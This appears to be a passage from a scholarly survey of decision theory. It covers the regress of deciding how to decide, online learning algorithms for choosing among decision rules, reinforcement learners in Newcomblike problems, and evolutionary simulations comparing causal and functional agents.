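We can avoid the transfinite levels and combine only the finite ones if we also assume that every computation has finitely many possible outputs, that the number of steps has a fixed maximum, and that each computation draws on only a fixed finite number of the sets S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. Lipman accepts that a maximum number of steps suits an agent with a deadline, but he finds it artificial when there is always time for one more computation.

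### In what sense the procedure is optimal

Lipman assumes that, at the fixed point, the agent chooses the option she *perceives* to be best. Her perceptions may be badly wrong. She may think that her calculator can handle the number when it cannot, or underestimate how long the work will take. But the model already includes every option she has for investigating these matters, and Lipman sees no other way to explain her choice, since someone who perceives one option as best would hardly take another. He concludes that economists can consistently describe people as having limited rationality while assuming that they choose an "optimal" decision procedure.

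The conclusion holds only for a suitable set of options, states and utilities. Lipman proves that a suitable set exists but does not show how to construct it, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given. He acknowledges that those perceptions are hard to explain, because they can depend on how someone presents the choice. An agent with a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice that the second is always better than the first, but she may not notice if the better one is listed 20,000th.

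The theorem also puts almost no restrictions on her utilities. An infinite set of options may not contain a best one, since each extra computation might look slightly worthwhile. Assuming that she takes the best option therefore means assuming that one exists.

Lipman says that the modeller, not the agent, goes through the levels. This avoids the absurd idea that anyone works through infinitely many questions before buying a book, but it also means that the theorem can't help a person who must stop at a finite level decide where to stop. If she asks whether to check her medical records, the theorem implies only that some model represents her as choosing what seems best. Some of her uncertainty remains even at the fixed point, because no procedure can resolve her uncertainty about that procedure.

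This difference in aims explains how Lipman and Mongin can both be right. In Mongin's model, each level finds a best rule without counting the cost of the search, so the next level always has to correct for that cost. In Lipman's, the agent makes one choice from all her options and counts the costs as she perceives them. Because his model does not require her to calculate which option is best, it provides no method for doing so.

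### When it is rational to stop

In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what makes it rational for people to stop deliberating at some finite point, as they in fact do. Lin's answer is roughly that an agent may stop when deliberating further about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts.

If the patient could check her records by glancing at the front page, checking would be obviously better than guessing, and she should do it. If checking cost 0.25, a full calculation would still show it to be better by 0.05, but not obviously so. She could therefore take medicine 2 without further thought.

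The condition needs the word "obviously" because if she had to calculate whether further thought was worthwhile, the calculation would raise the same question again. The condition has to concern what she can see without more deliberation, so it cannot guarantee that she stops at the best point. An inattentive person may overlook an easy, useful check and still be rational to stop by this standard.

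### Theories about theories about theories

A second regress would arise even if thinking were free. An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct needs a way to weigh the theories, and she may be unsure about that too. There is a theorem on when this uncertainty resolves itself. It assumes that all the theories measure the value of an act on one scale on which differences are meaningful, and it has these conditions:

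- The agent gives positive credence to only finitely many theories.
- Each theory is *complete*, which means that it gives an act a value for every probability distribution over the values from the level below.
- Each theory is *continuous*, which means that small changes in those values make only small changes in its own.
- The correct way to treat uncertainty is the same at every level, so her theories and credences are too.
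- If every theory at some level values an act at x or more, and at least one values it above x, then the act's value for her is above x. The same applies in the other direction.

The last condition requires the theories to compromise, so the gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks at each level. The gap shrinks to zero by the theorem, leaving one value for each act. If the highest and lowest values approached two different limits, applying the theories once more at those limits would narrow the gap by a definite amount. The gap would narrow by nearly as much at the levels just before the limits, by continuity, so the values would already have passed the limits.

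Suppose the patient has a credence of 0.5 in expected utility theory and 0.5 in a cautious theory, which values an act at the average of its expected and lowest values. At level 1, she uses each theory to evaluate the medicines given her uncertainty about the illness. At level 2, she uses each theory to evaluate them given her uncertainty about the level 1 theories. For medicine 1, the level 1 values are 5.4 under expected utility theory and 4.2 under the cautious theory. At level 2, expected utility theory gives the average of these values, 4.8, and the cautious theory gives the average of 4.8 and 4.2, which is 4.5.

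| | Medicine 1, expected utility | Medicine 1, cautious | Medicine 2, expected utility | Medicine 2, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 6 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Level 3 | 4.65 | 4.575 | 4.125 | 3.94 |
| Limit | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4 | 4 |

The gap between the theories shrinks to a quarter of its previous size at each level. They rank the medicines differently at level 1, but from level 2 on both rank medicine 1 higher. No later level can reverse this, because medicine 1 will always be worth more than 4.5 and medicine 2 less. This patient can therefore stop after two levels.

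She cannot always settle a comparison at a finite level. If a third treatment were worth 4.6 under either illness, it would be exactly as good as medicine 1. But at every finite level, expected utility theory would rank medicine 1 above it and the cautious theory would rank medicine 1 below it. She could discover the tie only by working out the limit.

Maximin does not satisfy the last condition, because it never compromises. If the patient gives maximin a credence of 0.01 and expected utility theory 0.99 at every level, the highest value of medicine 2 falls by 1 per cent at each level, from 6 to 5.94 to 5.88, and approaches 0. From level 20 on, even expected utility theory favours medicine 1, so maximin determines the choice although she gives it almost no credence. If she also gives some credence to maximax, which values an act at its best outcome, the gap between the highest and lowest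 values of medicine 2 never closes.

We can drop continuity and let the theories vary between levels if we again continue into the transfinite ordinals. The values still converge, provided that each level has finitely many theories and that these are complete and satisfy the compromise condition. Neither version of the theorem includes the cost of working through the levels, so neither answers Savage's question.

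Tarsney (2019) stops the regress over theories by arguing that at least one norm must apply to agents whatever they believe about it. He thinks the most plausible candidate is the *enkratic principle*, roughly the requirement that people act in line with their beliefs about what they ought to do. Even an agent who is uncertain about every moral theory doesn't need a further theory to determine whether this principle applies to her. Someone who doubts the principle will find this unsatisfying, although Tarsney would reply that her doubt does not release her from it.

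### Rational procedures and irrational acts

Thorstad considers the regress together with a second paradox, which he calls *rational irrationality*. A traveller wants a hotel that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. She looks at hotels one by one and books the first that meets all four conditions. This method, called *satisficing*, saves effort and usually works well, but here it leads her to reject an excellent $100 hotel six miles away and book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. She seems to have acted irrationally by following a rational procedure. The economist Frank Knight accepted this description in 1921, writing that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

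A common response, which Thorstad traces to Herbert Simon, is to call an act rational whenever it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the booking is rational. Thorstad objects that the view counts too many acts as rational. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. They may have a sensible policy about when to double-check a quick answer, since checking everything would take too long and any policy that checks less will miss some errors. But the answer is still a mistake, and if we judge it by the policy behind it, we have to call it rational.

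Others lower the standard, so that an act is rational if it is good enough. Jon Elster used this approach, called satisficing, to stop the regress by having the agent decide at some level to deliberate no further. Thorstad replies that a lower standard permits a home-owner to refuse a higher price for her house even if accepting it would bring no delay or risk. Lowering the standard also does not end the regress, because a satisficer still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to consider her options.

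His own proposal, *level separation*, is to evaluate acts and ways of deliberating separately. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way of deliberating does. The cost of deliberating affects only the second comparison. The traveller therefore deliberated rationally but booked irrationally, which is not a paradox. Parfit similarly distinguished a rational decision to take a drug from the irrational acts that followed.

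Thorstad adds that we should give procedures at least as much attention as acts. He describes a mother who borrows too much because feeding her children and paying her bills take up all her attention. Her family is then evicted. The loan was an irrational choice, but she allocated her attention as well as she could. Someone who thinks people should bear the consequences only of their own irrational choices will reach different conclusions about her depending on whether they consider the loan or how she allocated her attention.

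Level separation implies that an agent in the regress faces several decision problems instead of one that contains all the others. She faces a problem only at levels where she has real options, probably the first few for most people. Each problem can have its own solution. At the twelfth level, for instance, the best option may be to do nothing. We therefore do not need a limit like Lipman's.

This answers the worry that there might be no rational choice for the patient to make, but it does not give her a way to find that choice, since the standard at each level is still the highest expected utility. Whether she should check her records depends on whether checking costs less than 0.3, even if she has never worked out that figure. Level separation is a standard for judging procedures, and an agent who wants to know when to stop deliberating still needs a procedure she can carry out.

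### Deciding in advance how to decide

People and institutions often limit deliberation before a choice arises. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, uses that term for choices among strategies that make later decisions easier or unnecessary. He proposes choosing the strategy with the lowest sum of *decision costs*, the burdens of reaching a decision, and *error costs*, the losses from mistakes. He sorts the strategies by when the burden of deciding falls:

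| | Little thought in advance | Much thought in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Little thought at the time | Flipping a coin, small steps, many rules of thumb | Firm rules, presumptions, routines |
| Much thought at the time | Delegating to someone else | Agonising both before and during the choice |

Suppose someone faces a series of similar decisions. Thinking each one through takes 1 unit of effort and avoids all mistakes. Devising a rule takes 10 units, after which each decision takes no effort but leads to mistakes that are, on average, as bad as spending 0.2 units. The rule is better if she will make at least 13 decisions, since effort and mistakes then total 12.6 units with the rule and 13 without it. Rules therefore suit a legislature that sets speed limits or a person who decides never to drink before dinner. A presumption works like a rule but allows exceptions, so it reduces mistakes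 but requires some extra thought.

Small steps suit an agent who has little reliable information and fears consequences she cannot foresee. Sunstein's examples include a couple who live together before deciding whether to marry, and judges who settle only the case in front of them. Flipping a coin is reasonable when the options seem equally good, and some legal systems choose jurors by lottery. Thinking hard both beforehand and at the time of the decision is usually a waste, but Sunstein says it may be appropriate for decisions such as whether to leave a marriage or start a war.

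Real costs are harder to add up than those in the example. Sunstein lists anxiety, boredom, guilt and unpopularity among the costs of deciding, and says that no simple measure covers them all. People also care about who is responsible for a decision. A person may want to make it herself even if someone else would make it better, or may want to avoid making it. For example, an independent central bank can refuse to expand the money supply when unemployment is high, which spares an elected president an unpopular decision.

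Choosing among these strategies is another decision, so in principle the regress could continue. In practice, people can often choose by features they notice without calculating, such as how often a decision recurs, whether a mistake could be reversed, and whether they know a trustworthy expert. Judging how reliable these signs are may take experience with them. Delegation reduces the agent's own burden the most, but partly by passing it to someone else. A patient who trusts her doctor has only one easy decision to make, while the doctor still has to decide which medicine to prescribe and how long to think about it.

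## Learning which decision procedure to use

A doctor who treats many patients can try several decision procedures, compare the results and gradually come to rely on the ones that do well. We can model this as a repeated choice among N procedures, where each use of a procedure brings a payoff between 0 and 1. Her *learning shortfall* is the total payoff of the best single procedure, judged in hindsight, minus her own expected total.

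### Exponential weights

Suppose the learner finds out after each round what every rule would have paid. The doctor can do this if she eventually learns which illness each patient had. The *exponential-weights* algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give each rule a weight of 1.
2. Pick a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and use it.
3. When the round is over, note the payoff g of every rule, including those not used.
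4. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(ηg), where η is a positive number fixed in advance, and return to step 2.

These probabilities maximise free energy for an agent who initially gives every rule equal probability, if β equals η and a rule's utility is its total payoff so far.

To find the largest possible shortfall, we can follow the sum of the weights over T rounds. It starts at N and ends no lower than e^(ηB), where B is the best rule's total payoff, because the best rule's weight alone is that large. In each round, the logarithm of the sum rises by at most η times the learner's expected payoff, plus η²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. If L is the learner's expected total, then

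ηB − ln N ≤ ηL + η²T/8

and so

B − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

learning shortfall ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For four rules and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.105 and the shortfall is at most about 26, or 0.026 per round. The limit rises only to about 59 with 1,000 rules, which could be 1,000 values of a parameter such as the exponent in Buchak's risk function.

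Suppose the doctor keeps facing the choice between the two medicines and divides the utilities by 10 so that they lie between 0 and 1. She will choose medicine 2 if she maximizes expected utility with a credence of 0.4 in illness 1, but medicine 1 if she uses maximin, minimax regret or maxmin expected utility. If 40 per cent of her patients have illness 1, the average utility is 0.6 for medicine 2 and 0.54 for medicine 1.

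| Patients treated | Lead of expected utility in total payoff | Probability that she uses it next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 100 | 6 | 38% |
| 500 | 30 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 99% |

If cases of the two illnesses are spread evenly over time, her shortfall after 1,000 patients is about 17, compared with 60 if she had used maximin throughout. If half of her patients turned out to have illness 1, medicine 1 would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, and she would gradually stop using expected utility. The fault would be in her credence of 0.4, not in expected utility, but the record of payoffs isn't enough to tell whether a rule or the beliefs used with it are at fault.

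The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the payoffs arise. They may even come from an opponent who knows the algorithm, as long as the opponent can't foresee the random picks. A learner who doesn't randomise has no such guarantee. With two rules, an opponent can always give 0 to the rule the learner is about to use and 1 to the other. After 1,000 rounds the learner has nothing, while the two rules' totals add up to 1,000, so at least one rule has a total of 500 or more.

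### When the learner sees only one payoff

A learner often sees only the payoff of the rule she used. The doctor may never find out which illness a patient had, or how the other medicine would have worked. She therefore has to keep trying rules that look poor, because an early run of bad luck could otherwise make her abandon a good one permanently.

The algorithm can still work with estimates in place of the missing payoffs. It counts 1 minus the payoff as a loss, divides the loss of the rule used by the probability of using it, and records a loss of 0 for every other rule. For example, if the doctor had a 0.25 chance of using maximin, used it, and got a payoff of 0.3, she records a loss of 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 for maximin. She records this figure a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so on average the estimate equals the true loss of 0.7.

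The estimates are right on average but vary much more than real payoffs, and this variation raises the limit on the learner's expected shortfall. For payoffs fixed in advance, the limit becomes √(2TN ln N), which is 2√N times as large as before. It is about 105 for four rules and 1,000 rounds. A limit above 60 would not protect the doctor, because she could lose at most 60 by using the worst rule every time.

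She can do better when several rules recommend the same act, because one use of medicine 1 tests all three rules that recommended it. *Exp4*, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, pools results in this way. With K acts, a version of it limits the shortfall to √(2TK ln N), which is about 74 for two medicines. This limit depends on the number of rules, N, only through its logarithm.

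### How people learn to select strategies

Psychologists use *strategy* for a decision procedure that people carry out, such as comparing two investments on the single most informative attribute. An early proposal was that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each strategy before selecting one. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (2008) objects that this could lead to a regress in which people must first decide how to decide. Fully analyzing the strategies would usually take longer than using the most accurate one for every decision.

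Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn from results instead. In their theory of *strategy selection learning*, a person has an expectancy for each strategy, a number for how well she expects it to do. She uses each strategy with a probability proportional to its expectancy, then adds the payoff she receives to the expectancy of the strategy she used. If two strategies start with expectancies of 10 each, and she receives a payoff of 5 from using one, its probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

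In one set of experiments, people repeatedly had to choose the best of several investments, each described by a number of attributes. Within minutes, they learned to use a simple strategy based on one attribute when it determined which investment was best, and to combine several attributes when no single one did.

In the 2008 paper, Rieskamp applied the theory to two earlier studies and found that it explained why participants had not anticipated from the start which strategy would succeed, and why those in the second study were slow to adapt when the environment changed. For example, suppose a person's expectancies are 90 for strategy A and 10 for strategy B, and from now on A pays nothing and B pays 1. She will use B only a tenth of the time at first, so B's expectancy will grow slowly. On average, she will make about 280 more choices before she is as likely to use B as A.

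Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, argue that people learn something more detailed. In their model, a person notices features of each problem, such as the number of options or how unequal the probabilities are. She learns to predict from these features how good a result each strategy will bring and how long it will take. She then favours the strategy with the highest

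expected utility of the result − (value of time × time taken)

while still trying others often enough to learn about them. Suppose a careful strategy brings a result worth 8 in five seconds and a quick one brings a result worth 6.5 in one second. If a second is worth 0.3, the careful strategy is better, by 6.5 to 6.2. If time pressure raises the value of a second to 0.5, the quick one is better, by 6 to 5.5. In experiments that Payne and colleagues reported in 1988, people did switch to faster strategies under time pressure. They also paid more attention to the most probable outcomes when the remaining probabilities fell off quickly.

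The two models make similar predictions when all the problems are of one kind. *When to use which heuristic*, an earlier paper by Lieder and Griffiths, accepts that strategy selection learning can explain how people adapt to such environments. The predictions differ when the problems are mixed. Suppose two kinds of investment problem are equally common and the strategies have these average results, after subtracting the cost of time:

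| | One attribute decides | Several attributes matter | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one attribute | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Combine all attributes | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

Under Rieskamp and Otto's theory, a person keeps one expectancy per strategy, so she uses any given strategy as often on one kind of problem as on the other and earns at most 6.5 on average. A person who learns from the problem's features can match the strategy to the problem and earn 8. Exponential weights is also limited to about 6.5 here, unless the list of rules includes one that picks a strategy based on those features.

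Lieder and Griffiths tested whether people choose a strategy by its average success or by learning from the features of each problem, using tasks that included sorting, arithmetic and risky choice. Participants learned from limited experience to choose the sorting method that suited each list, which theories based on average success cannot explain. Model comparisons and four new experiments also favoured learning from features.

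Some of this advantage is to be expected, because a model with informative features can fit a wider range of behaviour than one without them, which learns only averages. The new experiments are therefore better evidence than a closer fit to old data, since they tested predictions on which the theories differed. Shrager and Siegler's model of children's arithmetic (1998) is a third kind of theory, between these two. In it, people learn which strategy suits each type of problem, but the model assumes that they can already sort problems into types. Lieder and Griffiths's model also requires a list of features that people notice, and a person who overlooks the relevant feature will learn only an average.

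### When payoffs depend on the learner's policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose payoff depends on their *policy*, the probabilities with which they take each act, as well as on the act they take. In the settings discussed so far, a rule's payoff in any round did not depend on how likely the learner was to use it.

Their example is a self-driving car that alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using on a given day, so they treat it the same way in both cases, and careful driving may well have the better record. But if such cars always drove carefully, people would learn this and cut in front of them more often. Journeys would take longer, and some of the gain in safety would disappear.

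They also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows the agent's policy but cannot foresee its random choices. The opaque box holds 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing, and the other box always holds 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average payoff when it one-boxes | Average payoff when it two-boxes | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
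| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is to one-box every time. Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the average payoff of each act from experience and increasingly take the act with the highest estimate. Whatever its current policy, such a learner finds that two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. It therefore two-boxes more and more often, and its average payoff falls towards 5.

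A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every act it takes has the highest expected payoff available to an agent who follows that policy. Always two-boxing is strongly ratifiable, since under that policy two-boxing yields 5 and one-boxing yields 0. An agent who always one-boxes would get 15 instead of 10 by two-boxing, so that policy is not strongly ratifiable. The term comes from the view, disputed among philosophers, that a decision is rational only if the agent would still favour the act after taking into account that she had decided on it.

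Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges and its value estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to must be strongly ratifiable. Otherwise the learner would discover that another act has a higher payoff and change its policy. Standard methods of updating the estimates satisfy the accuracy condition if the agent keeps trying every act, its learning rates are suitable, and small changes in its policy change the payoffs only slightly.

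A learner that stops experimenting only has to meet a weaker condition. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the acts it takes have the same expected payoff, regardless of how good the other acts are. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one act. A learner could therefore stay with one-boxing if it gave up two-boxing early enough, but its higher payoff would be the result of experimenting too little.

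Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best. In one version of the case where Death predicts whether an agent will be in Aleppo or Damascus, Death knows the agent's policy. The agent gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. The only ratifiable policy is to go to each city with probability 0.5, and it is also the best policy, with an average payoff of 5.

Whether the learner finds this policy depends on how it experiments. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the act with the highest estimate except for a small, shrinking fraction of the time. It can never settle on equal probabilities, so it keeps switching which city it favors. Death can predict the learner's policy on each day and will nearly always find it, even if the learner visits both cities equally often over the years.

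A *softmax* learner chooses each act with a probability that rises smoothly with the act's estimated value, so it can settle on a mixture of acts. Bell and colleagues tested one in an uneven version of the problem, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each setting. The learner reliably found the best policy if it reduced its experimentation slowly enough.

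A ratifiable policy always exists when payoffs vary smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts whose only ratifiable policy is to take each a third of the time. They prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in this problem, because its updates push it away whenever it comes close to this mixture.

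They conjecture that the same happens in a simpler game. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies its policy, and it gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, which scores 0, while choosing among the three moves with equal probability averages −3. But paper scores 1 against an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner leaves the safe policy. In simulations, ε-greedy learners moved from one act to another in increasingly long cycles.

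Guaranteeing a small learning shortfall doesn't solve the problem either, because the shortfall compares what the learner received with what other rules would have received in the same rounds. In the Newcomb example, someone who always one-boxes gets 10 per round but has a shortfall of 5 per round, because two-boxing would have yielded 15 with the boxes as they were. Someone who always two-boxes gets 5 per round and has no shortfall. Keeping the shortfall small therefore leads to the poorer result, because the comparison holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as causal decision theory does.

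### Which theory trial and error leads to

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, reaches a different result for a learner who compares only payoffs she actually received. She follows what psychologists call the law of effect, repeating acts that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Suppose a predictor foresees her act with 99 per cent accuracy, even when she varies it. Her average payoff from each act will then approach the act's value under evidential decision theory, so she will learn to one-box.

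The two results are consistent because they depend on what the predictor responds to. If it predicts each act, one-boxing is followed by a full box, so one-boxing does better under trial and error. If it responds only to the learner's policy, the box is equally likely to be full whether she one-boxes or two-boxes that day, so two-boxing does better in her records. Bell and colleagues consider the second version more realistic for artificial agents, because someone with access to an agent's source code may be able to work out its probabilities but not its pseudo-random picks.

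*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested standard reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards, in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs learned the acts with the highest expected utility. The paper concludes that the result depended most on what the designer rewards and how.

A learner facing the second kind of predictor could instead estimate the value of whole policies. She would consistently one-box for one period and two-box for another, then compare the averages of 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues say that learning to predict payoff as a function of the policy in principle avoids the failures they describe, though it is unclear how practical this is. The number of possible policies is usually enormous, and each trial must last long enough for others to respond.

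*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up this suggestion, describing an agent for simple one-state problems, including Newcomb-like ones. The agent ranks policies by the lowest expected payoff consistent with its beliefs, much as in maxmin expected utility. It can allow for the possibility that none of its models of the environment is exactly right, or that its policy affects the payoffs.

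### Bounded inductive rationality

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop the comparison with payoffs the learner didn't receive. Their reason is a problem in which a computer program chooses between two options. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the program, when run on this very problem, chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B.

A program that always picks A receives 0.5 per round when B would have given 1, and one that always picks B receives nothing when A would have given 0.5. Any program that doesn't randomise gets 0.5 less in every round than the other option would have given, so its total shortfall grows without limit. A program with access to unpredictable random numbers can avoid this, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should *require* an agent to randomise. They add that reducing the shortfall can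 also reduce the rewards the agent actually gets.

In their alternative, the agent makes a choice in each round and estimates the reward it will receive. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions in the long run:

- Its estimates are not too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

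The agent can therefore ignore an attractive promise only if it has good evidence that the promise is false. In the problem with options A and B, the promise made by the hypothesis "choose A and get 0.5" is true every time. The agent can't reject this hypothesis forever, so its estimates must eventually stay at 0.5 or above. Since the estimates can't be too high on average, the agent must earn 0.5, which it can do only by choosing A nearly always. This argument doesn't depend on the reward B would have given.

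The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The agent receives the promised amount whenever it tests the hypothesis "one-box and get $1,000,000", but never when it tests "two-box and get $1,001,000". It therefore learns to one-box, in agreement with evidential decision theory.

The criterion also covers Savage's problem of betting on remote digits of π. Suppose in each round the agent can take a known sum between 0 and 1, or receive the value of a binary digit too remote to compute. If the agent lacks the computing power to predict the digits, it learns to treat each as worth 0.5, so it takes the known sum when that exceeds 0.5 and otherwise bets on the digit.

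Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, which add up without limit over time, so that it can bid again after losing its money. The total allowance paid per round shrinks to zero, so in the long run the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average.

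The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. The same amount wouldn't be enough because, except in trivial cases, an agent that meets the criterion can't belong to the class of procedures it is testing.

The drawback of this generality is that the criterion concerns only the long run. An agent could choose badly for the first million rounds and still meet it, whereas exponential weights limits the loss over the first 1,000. The criterion also does not always determine the outcome when several learners interact. Two agents that meet it and repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma may learn to cooperate, even though each considers only its reward in the current round. But they may also end up close to almost any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. Learners that minimise their shortfall, by contrast, end up defecting.

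### An evolutionary simulation

A population can also "learn" if successful agents leave more copies of themselves. Topper (2020) simulated competition between causal and functional agents in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. In each generation, the agents play a game for 100 rounds. About 1 per cent of them then reproduce and 1 per cent die, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1 per cent change to a random type.

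The main game is a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 1. The 10,000 agents start as equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, functional agents, and causal agents, who always defect. Before each game, each player gets a signal of the other's type, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Functional agents work out that they should cooperate only if the signal identifies the other player as functional, because such a player is likely to reach the same decision. In the first generation, functional agents average 6.8, causal agents 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Over later generations, functional agents come to make up most of the population.

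Topper varied the conditions:

- **Signal accuracy.** At 60 per cent or below, functional agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved exactly like causal agents and did equally well. They came to dominate from about 65 per cent upwards.
- **Payoffs.** Functional agents also did well in six runs with random payoffs that kept the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Starting numbers.** When causal agents began with a large majority, functional agents still dominated in the end, but only with mutation. Without it, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

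The last result suggests that the takeover began with random changes of type. Functional agents started to cooperate only when the two populations were about equal. Until then the two types behaved alike, so differences in success could not have brought their numbers closer together.

Functional agents average 9,910 per round and causal agents 1,100 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, when the prizes are 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Functional agents spread quickly even when the starting population had none. Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, keeping the accuracy above 50 per cent. Functional agents took over in three of six runs. In the other three, the predictor was too unreliable or the prizes too similar for one-boxing to earn more, so both types took both boxes.

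In the third game, everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess, choosing a number from 0 to 100. A third of the agents guess at random. In Topper's model, causal agents account for the random and functional agents but ignore other causal agents. They guess 23.68 in the first round, while functional agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. In the long run, functional agents make up about 78 per cent of the population.

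This result depends heavily on how Topper modelled the causal agents, as Topper partly acknowledges. Under causal decision theory, an agent can predict what other causal agents will guess, as long as she assumes that her own guess won't influence theirs. If the causal agents had predicted one another correctly, both types would have guessed 20 and neither would have had an advantage.

The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the assumption that no type can learn to send a false signal. Suppose a few defectors looked functional 90 per cent of the time. In a population of functional agents, who average 6.7 against one another, these defectors would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. They would spread until there were enough of them to make the signal useless. The simulation also doesn't specifically support functional *reasoning*. A simple type that cooperated whenever it received the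 right signal, like Gauthier's constrained maximisers, would earn just as much without any theory about what its decision function implies.

A causal theorist can accept these results, just as she accepts that one-boxers usually end up richer.

### What learning leaves fixed

A learner always adopts a decision procedure through an updating rule that her experience has not selected. Exponential weights needs a value for η, and the best value depends on how many rounds there will be. A softmax learner needs a schedule for reducing its experimentation, and in the problem with Aleppo and Damascus this schedule determined whether the learner found the best policy.

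She could learn the updating rule too. For example, she could run ten copies of exponential weights with different values of η, and use exponential weights again to choose among them. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds at most √(500 × ln 10), or about 34, to the shortfall of the best copy. But she also has to choose a value of η for the upper level, which leads to the same kind of regress as deciding how to decide.

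The measure of success is also fixed in advance. The doctor judged rules by their total payoff, which favours a rule that maximises expected utility with accurate credences. If she had judged them by their worst result, the same records would have favoured maximin, because medicine 1 never gives less than 0.3 and medicine 2 sometimes gives nothing. A doctor who was unsure which measure to use could not decide by looking at more patients, because she would need a measure to evaluate their results.

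Sometimes another agent supplies the measure. Oesterheld (2019) considers an artificial agent that tries to maximise the score it gets from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's act. Depending on the situation, the agent's behaviour is described either by the decision theory it uses to seek a high score or by the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. If the overseer scores each act in Newcomb's problem by its causal expected utility, without looking in the boxes, two-boxing always scores higher. An agent that learns from these scores will two-box, even if it would have learned to one-box had it been paid what was in the boxes.
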